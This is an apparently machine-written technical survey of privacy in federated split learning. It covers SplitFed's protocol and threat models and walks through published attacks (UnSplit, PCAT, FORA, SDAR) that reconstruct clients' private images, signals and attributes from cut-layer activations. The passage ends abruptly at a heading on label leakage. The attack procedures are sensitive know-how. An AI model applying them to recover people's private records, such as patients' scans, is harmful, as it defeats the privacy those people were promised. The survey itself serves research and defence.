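# Trust in the central server in federated split learning: activation leakage, gradient exposure and single points of failure

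## How federated split learning works and what each server sees

Federated split learning trains one neural network on data that stays with many separate clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client runs the first few layers of the network on its own records, and a central server runs the remaining layers. Hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way without pooling their scans, and weak devices can take part because most of the computation happens on the server. But clients depend on the server, which receives numbers they computed from private data and sends back numbers they use to adjust their own layers. How much a client has to trust the server depends on which numbers are sent, and to whom.

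### Training a network and dividing the work

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training needs examples with the right answers attached, and those answers are the labels. In the forward pass an example goes through all the layers and comes out as a prediction, and a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into a single number. The backward pass, or backpropagation, runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Every weight $w$ then moves a small step against its gradient,

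$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over small batches of examples, often many thousands of times.

A layer's weight update depends only on the values from its forward pass and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Two computers can therefore split a neural network between them if the one holding the earlier layers sends its activations forward and the other sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations.

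Federated learning, the older of the two methods that federated split learning combines, does not use this property. The term comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a Google team that wanted to train models on the photos and typed text on people's phones without collecting either. In each round a server sends the whole current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains its copy on local data and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back:

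$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total, so clients with more data get more weight. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that "some trust of the server" coordinating the training is still necessary. Every client must also be able to store and train the full model, which small sensors and cheap phones often cannot do.

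Split learning leaves the client with much less to compute. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) describes it with two parties, Alice, who has the data, and Bob, who has a supercomputer. Alice runs the layers up to a chosen point, the cut layer, and sends Bob the output along with the labels. Bob runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, backpropagates to the cut and sends Alice the gradient there, which she uses to compute the gradients for her own layers. If $F_a$ is Alice's part and $F_b$ is Bob's, then $F_b(F_a(x))$ is the full network $F(x)$, and by the chain rule the two-part backward pass gives the same gradients as the ordinary one. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 92.43% accuracy when several parties trained it and 92.45% when trained on a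 single machine.

Split learning requires much less computation from clients than federated learning does. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, report that with 100 clients training an image network on CIFAR-10, each client performed 0.1548 trillion arithmetic operations under split learning and 29.4 trillion under federated learning, about 190 times as many. Which method needs less communication depended on the number of clients in a second comparison, which used a different network. With 100 clients, split learning needed 6 gigabytes per client and federated learning needed 3. With 500 clients, split learning needed 1.2 gigabytes per client and federated learning needed 2.4.

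Original split learning has one serious practical flaw, which is that clients take turns. Before each turn a client fetches the weights of whichever client trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file from a server, and everyone else sits idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, proposed the obvious remedy of letting all clients work at once and then averaging their layers as federated learning does. They estimate the gain with a simple cost model. Let $K$ be the number of clients, $p$ the total amount of data, $q$ the size of the output at the cut layer, $R$ the transmission rate, $|W|$ the size of the full model and $\beta$ the fraction of it that a client holds. Time spent on communication in one pass over the data is then

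$$\frac{2pq}{R} + \frac{2\beta K|W|}{R} \ \text{ for split learning}, \qquad \frac{2pq}{KR} + \frac{2\beta|W|}{R} \ \text{ for SplitFed},$$

which is $K$ times less, at the cost of a short averaging step.

### One round of SplitFed

SplitFed uses two servers. The main server trains the later layers of the network, with weights $W^S$. The early layers, with weights $W^C$, run on the clients, and the aggregation server, which Thapa and colleagues call the fed server, combines the clients' copies of them.

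1. The aggregation server sends every client the current client-side model, so that all of them start from identical weights.
2. Each client $k$ runs a batch of its private records $X_k$ through those layers. The outputs of the last one are the activations, $A_k = f_C(X_k; W^C)$. The literature calls them "smashed data".
3. The client sends the activations $A_k$ and the matching labels $Y_k$ to the main server.
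4. The main server runs the activations through its own layers, compares the predictions with the labels and computes the loss. It then backpropagates through its layers until it reaches the cut, where it obtains the cut-layer gradient $dA_k = \partial \ell / \partial A_k$.
5. The main server returns $dA_k$ to client $k$, which finishes the backward pass using the chain rule, $\partial \ell / \partial W^C = (\partial A_k / \partial W^C)^{\top} dA_k$, and adjusts its copy of the client-side weights.
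6. After one or more passes over its data, the client sends its adjusted weights $W^C_k$ to the aggregation server.
7. The aggregation server averages the copies, $W^C \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} W^C_k$, and the next round begins with the averaged model.

Strictly, each client in step 6 sends its weights rather than a model update (the change in its weights). The aggregation server can compute that update by subtracting the starting weights, which it handed out.

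The aggregation server receives one update per client per round, while the main server receives activations for every record on every pass. The main experiments in *SplitFed* ran for 200 rounds with one local pass each, so the main server received 200 sets of activations for every training image, each computed with slightly different weights in the client's layers.

### Versions of the protocol

Thapa and colleagues describe two versions, which differ only in how the main server trains its layers. In version 1, the main server keeps a separate copy of its layers for each client, processes the clients in parallel and averages the copies at the end of the round. In version 2, it keeps one shared copy, processes the clients' activations one client at a time in random order, and updates the copy after each client.

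Version 1 uses a lot of memory because the server must hold a separate copy of its part of the model for every client. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) gives this as version 1's main drawback and describes version 2 as more accurate and less resource-intensive. The original experiments, which used five clients, only partly support the accuracy claim. Version 2 scored higher in five of seven pairings of dataset and network, mostly by about a point or less, while version 1 scored higher in the other two by about five points each. The VGG16 network did not converge on CIFAR-10 under plain split learning or either version of SplitFed, although it reached about 67% test accuracy under federated learning.

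The choice of version hardly affects privacy, because clients send the same things in both. Both remain in use. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) adopts the version 1 layout, with a replica of the server-side model for each client. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026) uses the shared copy and gives each client a small auxiliary network that supplies a local loss, so the client can update its layers without waiting for a gradient from the main server. This removes step 5 but not step 3, so the main server still receives activations. *Unlocking distributed intelligence* (Naseh, Bozorgchenani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes another scheme in which the server averages the clients' activations before running them through its layers, but the server still receives each client's activations before averaging them.

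In the basic protocol, the main server needs the labels to compute the loss, and a label can be as sensitive as the record itself, for instance when it states a patient's diagnosis. The U-shaped split, which Gupta and Raskar proposed, keeps the labels on the client by running the network's last layers there too. The client then holds a head (the first layers) and a tail (the last layers), with the server's layers in between.

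*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training proceeds when the client holds the model's head and tail and the main server holds the middle layers. The client sends the head's activations to the main server, which runs them through the middle layers and returns the output. The client passes that output through the tail, computes the loss against labels it never shares, and backpropagates through the tail. It then sends the main server the gradient at the cut between the middle layers and the tail. The main server backpropagates through the middle layers and returns the gradient at the cut between the head and the middle layers, and the client backpropagates through the head.

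Every batch therefore crosses the network twice in each direction, and Liu and colleagues put the communication volume at double that of the basic split. They consider the extra communication worthwhile for language models in particular, because the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a client who shares the labels also reveals the text.

Sharing labels is still common. In *BESplit* (2026), a method for clients whose data differ widely, each client sends its activations together with the corresponding labels.

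### Who sees what

The table shows what each party holds or receives in the two arrangements, assuming two separate servers and no additional protection. A client sees only its own records and messages, plus the averaged client-side model that every client receives.

| | Client | Main server, labels shared | Main server, U-shaped split | Aggregation server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Its own | No | No | No |
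| Labels | Its own | Yes | No | No |
| Activations | Its own | Yes, from each client | Yes, from each client | No |
| Cut-layer gradients | Its own | Yes, computes them | Yes, at both cuts | No |
| Model updates | Its own | No | No | Yes, from each client |
| First layers (head) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Middle layers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last layers (tail) | Only in the U-shaped split | Yes | No | Only in the U-shaped split |

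In the U-shaped split, the main server no longer has the labels or the last layers, but it still receives activations from every client. Little changes for the aggregation server, except that it now averages the tail as well as the head.

Real designs do not always keep the columns separate. In the system that *Optimizing Split Federated Learning with Unstable Client Participation* (2025) analyses, the main server sends its layers to the aggregation server, which joins them to the clients' layers and so holds complete models. Thapa and colleagues allow the main server to do the averaging too, provided the updates are encrypted. Without encryption, a single machine would see everything in the last three columns that its version of the protocol produces.

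### Honest-but-curious, malicious and colluding servers

An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from the messages it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) specifies that, in federated learning, such a server does not modify the model, the loss function or the training procedure, or interfere with what runs on the client. It can still store the messages indefinitely, use them in any way, and train its own networks on auxiliary data, meaning public data that resembles the clients' records.

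A malicious server may do all of that and also depart from the protocol. In split training, it can do so most directly by altering the cut-layer gradient it sends to clients. A SplitFed client applies whatever gradient it receives and has no copy of the server's layers to check the calculation against. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of robust ways to verify training integrity among split learning's main weaknesses.

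In these definitions, "server" refers to whoever controls the machine. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines the attacker as someone with root access (full administrative control), whether by design or because they broke in. An honest company can therefore have a server that is malicious in the technical sense, for example if an intruder controls it.

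Collusion means that parties who are supposed to stay separate pool what they see. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) describes this as a collective view, the union of everything the colluding parties observe, which in the worst case covers the server and all clients but one. If the two servers in the table collude, they can combine the activations with the weights that produced them. A colluding client can supply much the same weights, since it receives the averaged client-side model every round. Whether it is reasonable to assume non-collusion depends largely on who runs each machine.

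*SplitFed* assumes a mild threat model in which both servers are honest-but-curious, no parties collude, and all messages are encrypted in transit. Clients behave honestly during training and may misbehave only later, by feeding hostile inputs to the trained model. The paper also expects "a certain level of trust" to exist before training starts. In its example, hospitals work only with platforms they trust and drop out if a platform turns out to have malicious clients or servers.

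A reconstruction attack rebuilds a client's private input from what the client sent, and researchers judge it by comparing the result with the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding values, such as pixels. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and the size of any other error depends on how the values are scaled. The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. For text, the usual measure is the share of the original's tokens (words or word pieces) that the attacker recovers correctly.

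### The original argument for privacy

Thapa and colleagues do not set out their case for SplitFed's privacy as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Raw data never leaves the client.
2. The main server never receives the client-side weights or any updates to them.
3. The main server and the aggregation server do not collude.
4. Both servers follow the protocol, however curious they may be.

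If all four hold, the main server has the activations but not the weights that produced them. According to this argument, it would have to work out those weights before it could recover the records.

Gupta and Raskar argue that Bob could build a decoder for Alice's activations only if she revealed the current parameters of her layers. They claim he cannot discover those parameters if her part of the network contains at least one fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. The neurons in such a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so a layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent arrangements. For 4,096 neurons, that number has more than 13,000 digits, and testing one arrangement per second would take Bob longer than the age of the universe. (One inequality in the proof, $N! > (N/2)^N$, fails from $N = 6$ upwards, but $N!$ does outgrow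 any exponential, so the conclusion about the size of the search still holds.) Gupta and Raskar present the argument as a sketch and say that a rigorous information-theoretic analysis is beyond the scope of their paper.

In *SplitFed*, Thapa and colleagues adopt this argument and cite it. They call it "highly unlikely" that the main server could infer the client-side weights and the raw data, provided that the client's fully connected layers have enough nodes. They warn that the possibility "can be high" with a smaller client-side network, and suggest changing the client's loss function to control it. They also add calibrated noise on the client side as a precaution against an honest-but-curious server. Avent and colleagues list formal privacy guarantees for split learning as an open problem.

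The condition about size works against the reason for splitting a network, which is to give weak devices as little of it as possible. The configurations that Thapa and colleagues tested also don't meet it. They cut the image networks LeNet and AlexNet after the second layer, ResNet18 after the third and VGG16 after the fourth, so the fully connected layers of all four are on the main server's side.

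## Activation leakage: rebuilding images and records from what the client sends

Since 2019, several groups have built attacks that recover clients' records from the activations sent to the server. The strongest need neither the client's weights nor the layout of its layers, and the server can run them while following the protocol exactly. These attacks undermine SplitFed's privacy argument, which assumes that the main server cannot reconstruct records from activations without the client's weights.

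### Keeping data local and keeping it confidential

If a client's only layer copies its input, so that $f_C(x) = x$, the client can follow the protocol exactly, computing on its own machine and sending the main server only activations, and the server still receives every record in full. No engineer would design such a layer, but the protocol does not limit how closely a real layer may resemble it. Split learning by itself guarantees that the original data stays on the client's machine, but not that others cannot work out what it contains.

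Real layers do transform their input, but their output is often large enough to preserve it. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The version of ResNet-18 adapted to images of this size starts with 64 filters at full resolution, so its first output has 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, about 21 times as many as the image.

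Because the layer outputs more values than it takes in, anyone who knows its weights can easily undo it. The 64 values at each position in the output all come from the same 3 × 3 patch of the image, which holds 27 colour values, so an attacker has 64 linear equations in 27 unknowns. The usual next step, a function called ReLU, replaces negative results with zero and so removes some equations. If half survive, the attacker still has 32 equations for each patch, and the overlap between neighbouring patches adds more. Linear algebra will then usually recover the image.

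The number of values a layer outputs can show that the layer doesn't have to lose information about its input, but not that it preserves that information, since every one of 65,536 outputs could be zero. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) go further in *Unleashing the Tiger* and call splitting a network a form of "security through obscurity", because neural networks are smooth functions, which lend themselves to inversion.

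In federated learning, a model update blends the contributions of many records, and large batches make them harder to separate. Each set of activations, however, corresponds to exactly one record. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) points out that increasing the batch size may therefore do little to hide that record.

### Two ways to invert a layer

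An attacker who holds the activations $A$ of an unknown record and knows the client-side weights $W^C$ can treat inversion as an optimisation problem:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \ \lVert f_C(\tilde{x}; W^C) - A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{x}).$$

The attacker starts from random noise $\tilde{x}$, runs it through the client's layers and measures how far the result lies from $A$. Backpropagation gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and the attacker updates the image while keeping the layers' weights fixed. After enough steps, the image produces nearly the same activations as the private record. The second term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is scaled by $\lambda$. It penalises speckled images, which are unlikely to be photographs.

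The alternative is to train a second network, an inverse network or decoder $D$, to turn activations back into inputs. The attacker collects images $x_i$ together with the activations they produce and minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert D(f_C(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

An attacker can train a decoder without access to the weights, using only matching pairs of inputs and activations. Most of the computation happens during training, because the trained decoder rebuilds each new record in one pass, while a search for the input has to start again for every record.

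The main server in split training normally doesn't have the weights of the client's layers and can't run its own images through them to collect pairs of images and activations. Most attacks on split training therefore begin by building a substitute for those layers, which the server can inspect and query freely, and then apply one or both of these methods to the substitute.

Gupta and Raskar's counting argument is weak evidence against reconstruction. The $N!$ orderings of the neurons in a fully connected layer all compute the same function, so an attacker could use any of them, and gradient descent does not try them one at a time. The order of the neurons at the cut does matter, but the server sees it in the activations.

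### From known weights to a known architecture

*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) describes attacks on a trained network split between a device and an untrusted cloud, at three levels of attacker knowledge. A cloud that has the weights of the device's layers uses the formula above to search for the input. A cloud that can only query those layers trains an inverse network. A cloud that has neither the weights nor query access, but has some information about the underlying data, must first build a substitute for the layers. The attacks recovered inputs in all three settings, with varying accuracy.

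Collusion makes the two stronger settings possible in SplitFed, although they seem remote from split training. One colluding client can give the main server the averaged model from the start of a round, and every other client processes its first batch with exactly those weights. Suppose a victim holds 1,000 records, shuffles them every round and trains in batches of 50. Each record then has a one in twenty chance of landing in the first batch. Over 200 rounds, the chance that it lands there at least once is $1 - 0.95^{200}$, or more than 99.99%. The main server could therefore attack practically every record using the exact weights that processed it.

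Without collusion the server has less to work with. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assumed an attacker who knows only the architecture of the client's layers, meaning their number, type and size. A server that designs the model would know this anyway. Their server creates a copy of the client's layers with random weights $\tilde{W}$ and searches for the input and the weights together:

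$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde{f}(\tilde{x}; \tilde{W}), A\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{W} \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde{W}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde{f}(\tilde{x}; \tilde{W}), A\big).$$

It alternates between the two, holding one fixed while it improves the other, because changing both at once often gave poor results.

The tests covered CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with cuts after each of the first six layers. Against a trained client, the mean squared error averaged 0.084 on MNIST, 0.149 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.083 on CIFAR-10. Against a client with random, untrained weights, the error was only somewhat higher, at 0.097, 0.189 and 0.089. Inverting one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer. The rebuilt images were closer to the originals than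 those from He and colleagues' attack without queries, but not as close as those from the attack with known weights.

A basic weakness of UnSplit is that matching the activations does not guarantee matching the input. If the attacker doubles the brightness of the candidate image and halves the weights of the first layer, the output stays the same. Because the attacker knows neither the image nor the weights, the search can settle on a wrong pair. Later tests on larger networks support this. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, found that UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every cut they tried. It was also slow, with one training step taking between 4,200 and 6,900 seconds, compared with less than a fifth of a second for the attacks that train a decoder.

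Being able to query the client's model helps an attacker a great deal by comparison. Erdoğan and colleagues counted how many images He and colleagues' query attack needed to match UnSplit's quality. It needed 12 on MNIST with one layer on the client, and 71 on CIFAR-10 with four. A colluding client could quickly supply that many.

### Learning from the server's own layers

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption that the server knows the client's architecture. It uses the main server's own layers, which have been trained on the client's activations. If those layers correctly classify the activations from a substitute client, the substitute's activations are probably close to the real client's.

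The server therefore needs a small set of labelled images for the same task, between 0.1% and 5% of the size of the private training set. In each training step, it first processes the client's batch as the protocol requires. It then picks some of its own images with the same labels as that batch, passes them through the substitute and its own layers, and updates only the substitute. Gao and Zhang found that training the substitute alongside the real network works better than training it afterwards, because the substitute can learn from all the intermediate states of the server's layers.

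On MNIST, with one image per digit and without using the activations, a network that the server trained alone reached 51.33% accuracy, a substitute that learned from the finished server layers reached 83.05%, and one that learned alongside them reached 90.7%. The real network, trained on 60,000 images, reached 99.18%.

To rebuild the records, the server trains a decoder on its own images and the activations the substitute produces for them, then applies it to the activations the client sent. The results are coarse because the server has so few images. The server then adjusts each rebuilt image until the substitute's activations match the client's.

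Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* that PCAT relies on part of the private data, which split learning is meant to withhold. This is true of many of PCAT's experiments, in which the server's images were a subset of the client's, but the method also runs on separate images. When Zhu and colleagues tested it that way on CIFAR-10, it still recovered a rough likeness of the client's images at shallow cuts but failed at deeper ones.

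### Matching the activations directly

Xu and colleagues' own attack, FORA, needs only unlabelled auxiliary data from the same general domain. It does not use the server's layers or the labels, and does not require the architecture. It is based on the observation that each trained network responds to different aspects of an image. Three networks that differed only in their random starting point attended to different parts of the same face. A decoder that works for one network may therefore fail on another, so the substitute has to imitate the particular client under attack.

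Throughout split training, the server trains the substitute so that its activations on public images resemble the client's activations on private ones. It measures resemblance in two ways. A discriminator network learns to tell the two sets of activations apart while the substitute learns to make them indistinguishable. The maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance, compares the averages of the two sets after mapping the activations into a space where those averages also reflect the shape of each distribution. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the substitute's activations and applies it to the activations it saved from the client's final training step.

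The private data were CIFAR-10, on MobileNet, and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, on ResNet-18. For CIFAR-10, the server had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, after Xu and colleagues removed the shared images. For CelebA, it had 10,000 faces from FFHQ. With the cut after the second layer, FORA reached an SSIM of 0.830 on CIFAR-10 and 0.476 on CelebA. PCAT reached 0.642 and 0.316, even though Xu and colleagues gave it 5% and 10% of the private images.

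The importance of the auxiliary data depends on what the images show. When Xu and colleagues replaced the outside images with held-out images from the same collection, the CIFAR-10 result barely changed, from 0.830 to 0.832, while the CelebA result rose from 0.476 to 0.777. They suggest that face collections are more sensitive to how their makers sampled and aligned the pictures. This is a concern for hospitals, because the server most likely to hold closely matching scans is one that another hospital runs.

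### How SDAR uses auxiliary data

Zhu and colleagues' attack, SDAR, requires more than FORA does, because its auxiliary images must be labelled and their classes must all occur in the private data. But it is aimed at harder targets. Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks were mostly tested on shallow cuts and very wide networks, whose large activations make reconstruction easy.

SDAR started from a plain attack that resembles PCAT, which fails at deep cuts because the substitute overfits the auxiliary images. The substitute learned to classify those images about as well as the real network classified the private ones, but the decoder then rebuilt auxiliary images almost perfectly and private ones badly. SDAR adds two discriminators to correct this. Let $g$ be the server's own layers, $\tilde{f}$ the substitute client, $D$ the decoder, and $X'$ and $Y'$ a batch of auxiliary images and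 their labels. In each training step, the server does the following.

1. It completes the ordinary step. It takes the client's activations $A$ and labels $Y$, updates $g$ and returns the correct gradient.
2. It runs $X'$ through $\tilde{f}$ to get imitation activations, and trains a discriminator $d_1$ to tell these from the real activations $A$.
3. It updates the substitute with $g$ frozen, so that $g$ classifies the imitation activations correctly and $d_1$ mistakes them for real ones:
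$$L_{\tilde{f}} = \ell\big(g(\tilde{f}(X')), Y'\big) + \lambda_1\, \ell_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(d_1(\tilde{f}(X')), 1\big).$$
4. It trains a discriminator $d_2$ to tell real auxiliary images from the images that the decoder produces out of the client's activations.
5. It updates the decoder, so that it recovers the auxiliary images from the imitation activations and also produces images from the client's activations that $d_2$ accepts as real:
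$$L_D = \mathrm{MSE}\big(D(\tilde{f}(X')), X'\big) + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(d_2(D(A)), 1\big).$$
6. It applies the decoder to $A$ and keeps the result as its reconstruction of the private batch.

The term $\ell_{\mathrm{BCE}}(\cdot, 1)$ is small when the discriminator classifies its input as real. The factors $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$ keep the discriminator terms from dominating the main objectives. The method is called adversarial regularisation because each network trains against an opponent that discourages it from merely memorising the auxiliary data. The decoder and the discriminators also receive the labels as input.

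Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, ResNet-20, of which the client held the first 15 layers. The private and auxiliary sets were the same size. SDAR's mean squared error was 0.0212 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Filling every image with the collection's average colour would give an error of about 0.06, and PCAT's error was barely better at 0.0568. Removing $d_1$ from SDAR raised its error to 0.0579, while removing $d_2$ raised it only to 0.0234 and removing the labels only to 0.0229. Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from making the imitation activations indistinguishable from the real ones, which is also FORA's central idea.

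SDAR's reconstructions get worse only slowly as the server knows less. The error was 0.0258 when the server's substitute for the client's layers had a different architecture, and 0.0297 when the auxiliary data was only a twentieth the size of the private set. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 0.0220 to 0.0329 when the auxiliary data lacked ten of the 100 classes. A U-shaped split, in which the client also keeps the model's tail and the labels, made little difference. SDAR adds a substitute for the tail, and on CIFAR-10 it inferred around 98% of the withheld labels while rebuilding the images with an error below 0.025. Its images looked only slightly worse than those from the active attack in *Unleashing the Tiger*, in which the server steers the client's layers with false gradients.

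Most of this evidence comes from split learning with one client. *ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) describes the same threat for SplitFed, where the main server also receives each client's activations separately. The attack is somewhat harder when clients have very different data. When Zhu and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, among ten clients, the error rose from 0.0300 to 0.0419. Their clients took turns, whereas SplitFed clients work in parallel from a common starting model, so the increase could differ in SplitFed.

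### Does a deeper cut protect the data?

Many designers assume that keeping more layers on the client protects its data, because later layers respond to more abstract features and a network can recognise a cat in a picture without retaining the colour of the sofa. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at increasing depth. Xu and colleagues ran the MobileNet tests, scored by SSIM, and Zhu and colleagues ran the ResNet-20 tests, scored by mean squared error. A "level" in ResNet-20 is a block of two layers, so level 7 means 15 layers on the client.

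| Network and measure | Cut | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, SSIM (higher is closer) | Layer 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 | – |
| | Layer 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 | – |
| | Layer 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 | – |
| | Layer 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 | – |
| ResNet-20, error (lower is closer) | Level 4 | Unrecognisable | 0.0237 | – | 0.0084 |
| | Level 5 | Unrecognisable | 0.0337 | – | 0.0118 |
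| | Level 6 | Unrecognisable | 0.0382 | – | 0.0140 |
| | Level 7 | Unrecognisable | 0.0568 | – | 0.0212 |

For each attack that works at all, reconstruction becomes less accurate as the cut moves deeper into the network. But the depth at which an attack fails depends partly on the attack. Someone who tested level 7 of ResNet-20 with PCAT would have concluded that the cut was safe, but SDAR then reduced the reconstruction error there by 63%.

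The size of the activations helps to explain why level 7 gives so little protection. When ResNet-20 is cut there, the client sends 64 channels of 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 numbers, which is more than the 3,072 in the image. Cuts at levels 8 and 9 produce just as many. Zhu and colleagues attacked those too, and at level 9 the error was still falling when they stopped after 40,000 training steps. At level 9, though, the client holds every convolutional layer and the server holds only 650 of the network's roughly 274,000 weights, so the client might as well train the whole network.

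Width matters as well as depth. Reconstruction improved when Zhu and colleagues doubled the number of filters in every layer and got worse when they halved it. Halving leaves 2,048 numbers at level 7, fewer than the image contains. These results are evidence against the common belief that wider networks resist inversion because they are more complex.

A deeper cut protects the input most when the added layers discard information. *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that inverts a trained network one block at a time, without real training images. On RepVGG-A0, a network for full-size photographs, high-level content survived through most of the layers. Inversion became harder after a layer that cut the number of values to a quarter, and reconstructions degraded sharply at the final two layers. FORA's failure at layer 4 of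 MobileNet fits this pattern. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio there was 10.45 decibels, a mean squared error of about 0.09, which is worse than a blank image. PCAT and UnSplit also failed at that cut.

A client can therefore gain real protection by keeping its layers narrow and placing the cut after the network has shrunk its output well below the size of the input. This requires more computation on the client, and narrow layers may reduce accuracy. Erdoğan and colleagues similarly concluded that more layers on the client increase security without guaranteeing it. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the error did not rise steadily as layers were added, and it fell from 0.111 with five layers on the client to 0.089 with six.

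Attackers have also begun to use generative models, which have learned what natural images look like and can fill in detail that the activations no longer carry. Xu and colleagues sharpened FORA's faces by adding StyleGAN, a face generator. *What Your Features Reveal* (2026) presents an attack that learns from a few pairs of images and activations, then uses a generative model to make its first estimate more realistic in a single step. It worked on five families of image network and at various depths. A generator will produce a convincing face whether or not it is the right one, so these results should be judged by whether the attack recovers the details that matter to the person, such as a tumour in a patient's scan.

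### Signals and tables

Some activations reveal the input without any reconstruction attack. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They plotted the channels that the client would send after two convolutional layers and found that some looked much like the original trace. They supported this with distance correlation, which is zero only if two quantities are independent, and dynamic time warping, which compares two curves while allowing for stretches in time. Each filter in a convolutional layer slides a short window along the signal, so the output keeps the order of the heartbeats and often their shape.

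Tables of customer or patient data behave differently. Their columns have no natural neighbours, so total variation is no help in the search, and networks for them usually start with a fully connected layer. If that layer has weights $W$ and $U$ is any rotation of the input, then

$$Wx = (WU^{\top})(Ux).$$

For any orthogonal matrix $U$, a client with records $x$ and weights $W$ sends the same activations as a client with records $Ux$ and weights $WU^{\top}$. The activations stay identical during training with ordinary gradient descent, because the update to the first layer is proportional to the input and rotates with it. A server that sees only the activations therefore cannot tell which client it is serving, however much computing power it has. Convolutional layers allow far fewer such transformations, because they apply the same small filter at every position, which fixes the layout of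 the image.

In vertical federated learning, each party holds different columns about the same people. For example, an advertising platform knows what visitors viewed, and an advertiser knows which of them bought something. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) argues that reconstruction in this setting cannot succeed without prior knowledge of how the data are distributed, and that fully connected networks resist the existing attacks.

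The protection depends on the server knowing little about the client's data and layers, though. A server that knows which columns the table contains also knows that ages are whole numbers below about 120 and that most people have a systolic blood pressure between 90 and 180. That already rules out most rotations, and a colluding client who supplies $W$ removes the ambiguity altogether. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether any attack can work when the server knows nothing about either the client's layers or its data, though they suspect it would be very hard if not impossible. Few real servers know so little, because the parties have to agree on the task and the network before training can start.

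### Learning about a person without rebuilding the record

In attribute inference, the attacker predicts a single fact, such as a person's sex, age or smoking status, directly from the activations. The server runs auxiliary records with known attributes through a substitute client and trains a classifier on the resulting activations. Attribute inference requires much less information than reconstruction, since a yes-or-no attribute is a single bit and a small image has thousands of values. Activations that yield only a blurred reconstruction may therefore still reveal the attribute. *Computational Privacy with Split Learning*, an MIT thesis, scores defences on both the quality of reconstructed inputs and the accuracy of predicting a sensitive attribute. It varies how many pairs of inputs and activations leak to the attacker and whether the attacker knows the client's weights and the general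 distribution of the data.

Membership inference means determining whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive if, say, every client is an HIV clinic. In split training, a server with the client-side weights could run the suspected record through the client's layers and look for the same activations in its logs, without inverting any activations. A deeper cut gives little protection, because even layers that discard most of an image rarely produce identical activations for two different images.

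## Gradient exposure: what cut-layer gradients and model updates reveal

The parties exchange gradients as well as activations during training. Researchers use "gradient leakage" for leaks from several kinds of message, which differ in who receives them and what they reveal.

In basic SplitFed, the main server computes the cut-layer gradient from the activations, the labels and its own weights. It already has all of them, so it learns nothing new from the gradient. The client that receives the gradient already knows its own records and labels.

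In a U-shaped split, the main server gets new information from the gradient that the client sends it at the cut between the middle layers and the tail. This gradient depends on the labels, which the server lacks, and has a separate row for each record.

Clients send their model updates to the aggregation server. An update combines many records, but the gradient of a layer's weights also contains the layer's input, which for the client's first layer is the private record.

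### Reading labels off a gradient

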